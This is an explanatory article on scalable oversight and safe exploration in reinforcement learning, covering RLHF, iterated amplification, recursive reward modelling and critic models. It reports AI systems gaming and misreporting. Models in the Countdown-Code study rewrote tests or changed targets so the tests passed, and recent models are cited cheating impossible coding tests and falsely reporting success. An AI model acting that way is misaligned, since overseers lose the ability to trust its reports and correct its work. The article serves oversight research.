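# Methods for scalable oversight and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

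## Two problems in supervising a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for what happened, and changes its behaviour to score higher in future. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots and coding agents.

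Supervision of a learning agent can fail in two ways. First, the agent's work can become too expensive or too hard for people to judge, so their scores no longer reflect its quality. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays accurate under those conditions. Second, the agent can do serious harm while it is still learning, before anyone has scored its behavior. Safe exploration means avoiding such harm throughout training as well as in the finished system.

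*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes both problems, along with three others, using a fictional robot that cleans an office with ordinary tools. This section uses the same robot to introduce the vocabulary.

### The cleaning robot

At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes where it stands, where the mess is, and whether the bucket is full. It takes an *action*, such as mopping a tile or lifting a cup, and the office changes in response. Its *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, and training changes that rule. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after an action, say 1 when the office becomes clean and 0 before that. If the robot can see the whole state, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

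Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in essence as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it lies 15 steps away and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps away, so a slower route scores slightly worse. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. One run from a starting state to an end point is an *episode*.

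A robot that only repeated the best routine it knew would never find a better one. A learning agent therefore has to *explore*, which means trying actions that currently look worse. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Other methods choose promising actions more often, or add a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried.

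The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model.

### Where the reward comes from

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but for most useful work, such as office work, somebody has to build a source of reward. Developers of language models now use three such sources.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model stands in for the people, who could never score every output themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human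 Preferences*, showed how to do this with large neural networks. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gives each clip a total score R, and those scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

A clip that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is very large.

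Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with another AI model, which is cheaper and more consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the usual summary of the trade-off, which is that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is low-noise, high-bias.

 Noise averages out as judgements pile up. A bias does not, and training will pass it on to the policy faithfully.

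Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this as an attempt to stop policies from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. RLVR works only where such a check exists, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of these methods, adds two other limits. Correct answers may be so rare early in training that the agent hardly ever receives a reward, and even a sound check usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Lambert therefore describes RLVR as a newer stage of training that is used alongside preference training rather than replacing it.

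### Reward hacking

Each of these sources is a substitute for what the designer cares about, and a policy can score well on the substitute without achieving the designer's goal. Reward hacking is earning high reward through errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. If the cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can collect that reward by closing its eyes. If its reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses, because cleaning offices normally uses bleach, it can increase its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

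Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task simple enough to measure reward hacking exactly. A language model must combine a few numbers arithmetically to reach a target. One file holds the problem and the model's answer, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. The reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate true score, not used in training, is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original problem. Any run with a reward of 1 and a true score of 0 is a hack. One model learned to rewrite the test so that it always passed, and another changed the target to a number it could reach.

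When the researchers trained eight off-the-shelf models directly on this reward, six got better at the arithmetic and two learned to cheat. Next, they trained the models that had not cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheats. When they then applied reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96%, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The models were small, and the researchers left the test file open on purpose. Still, the result fits trial-and-error learning, in which training can strengthen a hack only if the policy tries it at least occasionally.

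### The two problems in 2016

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and they classed reward hacking as a mistake in the objective itself. For scalable oversight, by contrast, they assumed that the designer knows the right objective, or knows whom to ask, but that asking takes too much effort to do often. For the robot, the ideal objective was roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours on every training episode, so training relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt or whether the user seems pleased.

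The easily checked signs mislead in some cases. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but only occasionally. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a short statement of the same problems, explains that asking too often would be annoying.

Amodei and colleagues discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning at more length than any other remedy. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them, so it has to learn which signs are easy to observe and predict the real reward. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is an even easier substitute. Hiding a mess under the rug would break the link between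 the user's reaction and the real reward, so a robot trained this way has a reason to avoid it.

The safe exploration problem can arise even when the objective is entirely correct, because the agent acts on too little knowledge. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do not distinguish between the two. Suppose the robot has 20 possible actions in front of the outlet and picks one at random a tenth of the time. On average, it will choose the disastrous action at least once every 200 steps. Such a mistake only loses points in a video game, but a real robot may destroy itself or end up in a state it cannot get out of.

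Engineers can often deal with this by hand. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are only a few possible disasters and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state the requirement more precisely: every policy during training must be safe, including those that training later discards. They also describe when the requirement makes sense. An agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can hardly meet it, because it could discover that an action is harmful only by taking it. The problem disappears while the agent trains in a faithful simulator, but such simulators are rarely available for robots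 or self-driving cars, and an agent that keeps learning after it moves to the real world faces the problem again.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The problem of limited human feedback, raised in 2016, proved fairly tractable. A year later, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison of the agents' behavior. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written reward.

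This works where a person can recognise good behaviour on sight. A reward model reduces the number of human judgements needed but does not improve their quality. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different obstacle, defining scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. It credits the idea to the 2016 paper, but a person could have judged that paper's cleaning robot after a few hours of inspection. More hours may not be enough if a system knows more than its overseer or is deliberately misleading them. Bowman and colleagues proposed to study this problem through sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the outcome afterwards.

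The later sense is now the usual one. *Scalable Oversight*, a definition page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this research appears, uses the term for reliable supervision of AIs "even as they become smarter than humans". *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies it to improving the reward signal on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, but not when they all overlook the same flaw, and training on their approval then leaves behind the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

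Bowkis and colleagues also collect evidence of problems in recent models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, and many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The concern is harder work, where a reviewer would have no test to check the model's report against.

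### Where the problems meet

An overseer who scores episodes after they finish cannot prevent the harm done in them. Suppose the robot shorts out the outlet in the morning, and the overseer watches the recording that evening and scores the episode as a disaster. The score is right and will improve the next policy, but the wiring has already burnt, and a more perceptive overseer watching the same recording could not have prevented that.

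Limits on harm also depend on judgement. The agent may have to keep its expected harm within a budget, as in a constrained Markov decision process, or satisfy a constraint at every step. Yang and colleagues define the second kind of limit with a function h, where a state x is acceptable when h(x) ≤ 0. The guarantee covers only the harms included in h. If h includes collisions and fires but not lost property, the robot can throw away people's phones without violating the constraint. Somebody has to decide what h includes, and for a power grid or a large piece of software, that may be as hard as judging the agent's work.

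The two problems overlap most directly when a person has to approve risky actions in advance. Amodei and colleagues noted that the agent might explore too often or too fast for a human to keep up. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a robot that acts ten times a second would get through 30 to 50 actions for each human answer. The agent would have to pick out the few actions worth asking about, which itself requires judging risk, and it would need something safe to do while it waits. Stopping is not always safe, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.

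The choice of method depends on what people cannot judge and which risks they cannot accept. An agent that does difficult work in the real world may need one method from the upper part of the table and another from the lower part.

| The difficulty | Method |
|---|---|
| People can judge the work, but not often enough | A reward model trained on a sample of their judgements |
| People cannot judge the whole task, but can judge its parts | Iterated amplification |
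| People miss flaws on their own, but can confirm one that a helper points out | Recursive reward modelling and trained critics |
| People cannot tell which answer is right, but can weigh opposing arguments | Debate |
| Some harm is tolerable, but its expected total must stay within a limit | Constrained reinforcement learning |
| No step may cause serious harm, and a safe starting region exists | Confidence bounds, safe sets and backup policies |
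| The policy is not trustworthy, but a person or program can check actions in time | Shields, safety filters and human intervention |

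## Splitting a hard task into parts people can judge: iterated amplification

Some tasks are too large for a person to judge as a whole, although they could judge each part. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) at OpenAI proposed iterated amplification, a way of training a model on such tasks.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can check the whole defence, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Repeated splitting eventually produces questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can divide any piece of the task into clearer pieces and do the smallest pieces themselves.

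### The procedure

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it ask AI assistants sub-questions. In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person and the assistants are copies of the model being trained.

1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it. A copy of the current model answers the sub-question. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question, and the system stores the transcript.
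2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from the transcripts to imitate the person's decisions about what to ask and what to conclude.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place on many more questions, while copies of the current model answer the sub-questions. This produces a large set of questions with answers.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly, without asking any sub-questions. This step is distillation.
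5. The improved model now answers the sub-questions, and the loop repeats.

The human predictor saves the person time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those. The person can then use the model's answers to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these in turn. The loop keeps working as long as the person and the copies of the model together do somewhat better than the model alone.

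This loop uses no outside reward. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, improves in a similar way, but the rules of the game determine who won. In amplification, the standard for a good answer comes from how the person divides the question and weighs the replies. Someone who compares two plans for a transit system must decide which benefits matter most and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these value judgements along with the skill.

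They trained their model by imitation, but they expected many important applications to use reinforcement learning, with a reward function learned from the amplified overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the imitation version "imitative amplification" and adds intermittent oversight, in which the person periodically inspects the model during training with the model's help.

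### HCH, the idealised limit

If distillation lost nothing and the loop ran forever, the model would answer like a person who could consult a copy of themself, who could consult further copies, and so on without end. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano named this limit HCH, which stands for the post's title. Nobody could run it, because even ten levels of consultation, with each person asking ten questions, would involve more than 11 billion copies. A comment under the post adds that training would need infinitely many rounds to reach the limit.

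HCH is a useful target because it separates what amplification would achieve with perfect training from what goes wrong in practice. Christiano did not know whether such a system would still reflect the person's judgement, or whether it would be as capable as the learning method behind it. He guessed that a model trained to predict the person's answers would probably be less capable than that method, but that a model rewarded for answers the person rates highly would probably be as capable.

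In the basic version, each copy answers one question and then its work is done. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit research lab Ought, describes a stronger version in which the person can send follow-up messages to a copy or refer other copies to it. The person could then ask what an unclear answer meant.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles with up to 64 elements. A hand-written program replaced the person and split each question by a fixed procedure. The program received correct answers only to the simplest questions, such as where a single round of a shuffle sends an item.

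| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Find its place after half the rounds, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the value of each of the two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
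| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 40 rounds of a shuffle, the program would split the problem into finding the item's position after 20 rounds and then finding where that position leads after 20 more. Splitting down to single rounds takes 40 look-ups. The trained model gives the answer directly, and may use a different method from the program's.

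For comparison, the researchers also trained the model directly on correct answers. With amplification, the model learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls per puzzle shown in the table. The aim was to match direct training, because nobody would have the correct answers to train on in a real task.

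The experiment showed that the loop can be stable without an outside reward. It did not test whether people can split real tasks, because no person took part and every puzzle had an exact procedure for splitting it.

### How errors grow

In the permutation puzzle, the program and its helpers were slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level below, because they needed several sub-answers to all be correct. These losses can become large over many levels.

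Suppose each question splits into four, for five levels. The bottom level then has 4⁵ = 1,024 questions. If each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and a single wrong answer spoils the result, then

P(final answer is wrong) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

The 341 steps that combine answers can also fail, and including them at the same error rate raises the figure to 74%. If we ignore those steps, checks on the bottom level would change the result as follows.

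| Arrangement at the bottom level | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| One answer to each question | 64% |
| A checker catches nine errors in ten, and someone corrects them | 10% |
| Three independent answers to each question, and the majority wins | 0.3% |
| Three answers, but one error in ten affects all three alike | 10% |

Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share some mistakes, as in the last row. Voting makes errors more likely on a question that most copies get wrong. If each of three copies is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

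A better safeguard is to test sub-answers against each other or against known facts. The 2018 program returned a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent. For shortest paths, it collected two candidates for the next point and checked that each was connected to the starting point.

In an early test with language models, splitting problems into steps improved accuracy, but the model still failed on most of the harder ones. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. Working step by step, GPT-3 solved 66% of problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer in one go, it solved 15%, 4% and 2%.

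*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went much further by adding redundancy. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Several model calls voted on each move until one option was three votes ahead. If each vote were wrong 0.1% of the time and there were only one wrong option, that option would win about once in a billion moves. The system would then fail to solve the puzzle about 0.1% of the time, while without voting it would almost always fail. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, so errors were probably more common on some moves than others.

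*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's structure fits the paper's theory, in which cross-checking makes errors shrink from level to level. But the theory only covers helpers that return nothing when they fail, not helpers that are confidently wrong. The puzzle was also easy to split, because each move has one right answer that follows from a short description of the position.

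### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied whether people can split open-ended questions. It called the idea factored cognition, which means dividing complex thinking into small tasks that each make sense on their own.

Ought (2018) started a project called Relay to see how people would divide work if nobody imposed a structure. Programmers took ten-minute turns on a mathematical problem and passed their notes and code to the next player. They started 40 problems and solved four. In one chain of 41 players, a one-line bug remained at the end. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, so these results are weak evidence of what a practised team could do.

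In March 2019 Ought switched from having people build answers from parts to having them judge finished answers by breaking the judgement into parts. *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons for the change. First, building an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of sub-questions, while experts and trained models could already produce many good answers without splitting the question up. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, a judgement that one answer is better than another can act as a reward, whereas a demonstration provides no way to score a model that cannot copy it exactly.

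In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge, but neither could falsify quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a different judge chose between the experts' replies under the same rules.

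Ought did not get this to work reliably. Participants did not discover good strategies by playing alone, and even skilled ones made avoidable mistakes, so several people had to do each piece of work. The trees were still too big. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 195 assignments, without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which is also how debate keeps the work manageable.

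Ought (2020) tried a simpler design using film reviews. An expert made a claim about a review and supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step seemed likely enough. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

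Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of the claims correctly with one level of supporting evidence and 69% with two. With two levels, it accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass makes the method reject more true claims as well as more false ones. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, an argument with five sound steps fails 41% of the time.

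Even 69% is generous, because the researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Other reasonable settings gave 55% or 59%. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step, and the difference between one level and two levels may have been due to chance.

Ought later moved on to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, a research assistant that also divides its reasoning into steps. OpenAI applied the idea differently, training models to summarise books from summaries of their parts.

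### Tasks that resist splitting

The film reviews also supported the main objection to amplification, that people lose some understanding when they cut a task into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could convey it. In another review, one paragraph was clearly favourable to the film, although the critic didn't say so in any single sentence.

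Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argued that splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and they have no competing interests to manage. Human organisations face more obstacles and still achieve things that individuals cannot. The trained model can also treat a problem as a whole, because it does not keep the splits.

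These replies answer the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but not the problem that parts can mislead. Ought described many of its false claims as more than 60% likely given only the supporting quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who sees such a quotation may be worse off than one who sees nothing. Distillation would not correct the mistake, because the model would learn the same misreading from the combined answers. The comparison with organisations is also weaker than it looks, because colleagues usually know the project's purpose and share much of the background, and factored cognition deliberately removes this context.

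Ought's remedy was to use larger trees and let the opposing expert explain a problem in words. The expert could then point out the irony directly, though each added step could introduce another error. So the objection is strongest for tasks where the meaning of a part depends on the whole, and Ought's experiments were too small to show how common such tasks are.

### Models that call themselves

More recent evidence comes from language models that split up their own work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long input in a programming environment instead of feeding it to the model. The model first receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words, then writes code to read parts of the text and call a language model on them. At depth 0, it can write code but cannot make these calls. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models,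 and at greater depths the models it calls can also split up their work.

The table gives scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-Coder. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every entry in a long list and adding up the labels. OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. CodeQA requires answering questions about a large codebase in which only a few files matter.

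| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

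Calling helpers improved results most when nearly every part of the input mattered and each part was simple to judge. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best without helpers. It also made many more programming errors than GPT-5, and with deeper recursion every helper had the same weakness.

How the problems were split also mattered. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts, recursion raised the newer GPT-5.2's overall score from 39% to 51%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 6%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 66% and the mathematics score to 32%.

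*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with mixed results, tested two other open models on 20 examples per condition, with one run each. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% without recursion to 42% at depth 1, then dropped to 34% at depth 2. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but written them in the wrong format. Kimi K2, which could already handle the text without recursion, fell from 87% to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. Both models also got worse at finding a single phrase in a long text, which they had done perfectly without recursion. When asked at depth 2 for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data.

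Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, found a similar divide between models when the models could look up passages of a statute as needed instead of reading all of it at once. On hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 34% to 11%.

Hiding the rest of a task from a helper can still be useful. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared models that solve each sub-problem in isolation with models that see all the earlier work. With enough training data, both did about equally well on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the models that saw everything failed because they had learned shortcuts, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the answer. Yang and colleagues assume that the right answer to a sub-problem depends only on how that sub-problem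 is stated. This holds for nested arithmetic but not for an ironic film review, where the meaning of one passage can depend on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues built recursive language models to handle long inputs, not for oversight. The model chooses how to split the task, no person judges the sub-answers, and the benchmarks have known answers. In the GPT-5 experiments, the stronger model coordinated and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces. Amplification instead requires a person to coordinate helpers that may come to know more than the person does.

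## Building helpers for the evaluator: recursive reward modelling and trained critics

Recursive reward modelling uses agents from earlier rounds of training to help a person judge an agent's answer, whereas iterated amplification helps a person answer a hard question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposed the method to extend training on human feedback to tasks whose results people cannot judge alone. The paper describes it as a form of amplification that learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

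### From one reward model to a chain of helpers

The first step is ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF. People have to keep judging the agent's behaviour while it learns. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues cite, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed, because nobody was correcting the reward model's errors as the agent found them.

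More feedback does not help if people cannot judge the results at all. Machine code may be too technical, a corporate network too complex, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem too slow to appear. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents in sequence:

1. People train agent A₁ on a task whose results they can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps people judge the results of a harder task. Their assisted judgements train a reward model, which trains agent A₂.
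3. A₂ helps people judge a still harder task, and so on.

One proposed use of recursive reward modelling is to train an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole novel to give a single judgement, and training needs many judgements. At the first level, people train helpers that each do one task, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar or describing how the characters develop. To train the plot summariser, for instance, people compare pairs of summaries, and a reward model learns from their choices. At the second level, the novelist agent writes two drafts. A person reads the helpers' reports on both and picks the better draft, and these choices train the novelist's reward model.

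The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If none of them evaluates the dialogue, the reward does not depend on it, and the agent has no incentive to write it well. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to identify what a proposed list of aspects to evaluate leaves out.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, reviewing a research paper usually takes much less work than writing one. The assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "no" can take as much work as finding the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the agent can also give an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. This does not always solve the problem. Judging a plan to stop climate change may raise hard economic questions, which may themselves require predictions about the climate,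 in which case the helpers' tasks never become easy.

An analogy with logic shows what a helper adds. Suppose an agent must write a program x that works on every input y. Nobody can try every input, but a helper can search for one that makes the program fail, and the person then only has to run the program on that input. Unaided, a person can handle problems of the form

∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the check φ".

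With one helper, the person can handle

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes the check for every y".

Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, "there is" or "for every". The analogy assumes that the helper finds a failing input whenever one exists. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next.

### Summarising whole books

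To check a plot summary of a novel, a person would have to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A program cut each book into passages, and GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At every level, people compared two summaries of the same input, and their choices trained a reward model. Above the lowest level, they read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book. Having people read whole books would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

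For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

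Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. The people giving feedback could not see this because they compared each summary only with its immediate input, so a faithful summary of a mistaken chapter summary counted as good. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on the opening passages of each book and the one summary that combined them.

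### Critics for summaries

A summary describes a piece of work for the evaluator, while a critic points out its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write and criticise summaries by imitating human examples of both. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model.

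People helped by the critic found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people without help, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. People may accept a false criticism that sounds convincing, so the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people with the critic. The writers considered about the same share of the criticisms valid in both groups, 73% without help and 71% with it.

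Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model detected flaws that it did not point out. They compared two ways of choosing between two of its summaries. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder criticism. The first method picked better summaries, so the model's estimates contained information missing from its critiques. This gap was about the same size in small and large models.

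The gap matters because an overseer can only use a flaw that the critic describes. It does not show that the model was hiding anything, since the model may, for example, have recognised the style of a careless writer without knowing of any particular mistake. The gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but on reading tests and addition problems, selecting answers using the critiques gave better results than using the estimates.

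Judging these summaries took people ten minutes at most, so the experiment says little about work that people cannot judge at all.

### Critics for code, and invented flaws

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task and trained their critic, CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning. People often cannot tell whether a reported bug is real, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

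CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial issues much more often than people did.

These two results are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include a real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

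reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus made the critiques more thorough but also led to more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would have required a separate set of human judgements. Pairing the critic with a person improved this trade-off. The pairs were more thorough than people alone and made fewer false claims than the critic alone.

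The critic also worked outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of the flawless answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports revealed nothing serious.

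McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling. They showed that people judge code better with help from a trained critic, but did not use those judgements to train a better code-writing model.

### Training on what critics write

Several groups took up the training step in 2026. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers. The larger model revised its answers using the critiques, then trained to respond without a critique as it would have with one, a form of distillation. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a second experiment, with different models and difficult science questions, the score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. The science result is fragile because 42.7% was the best of ten rounds on only 121 questions, and the last round scored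 39.3%.

Part of the benefit may come from having a second attempt. Before any training, the researchers gave the model four tries at each question and checked whether at least one was correct. They also tested bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where possible.

| Test | No critique | Weak model's critiques | Bad critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 72% | 85% | 82% |
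| Science questions | 75% | 77% | 68% |

Even bad critiques helped the model follow instructions, but they hurt its performance on science questions. During training, Jin and colleagues therefore kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. This requires a way to check the answers, which the overseer lacks on the hardest tasks.

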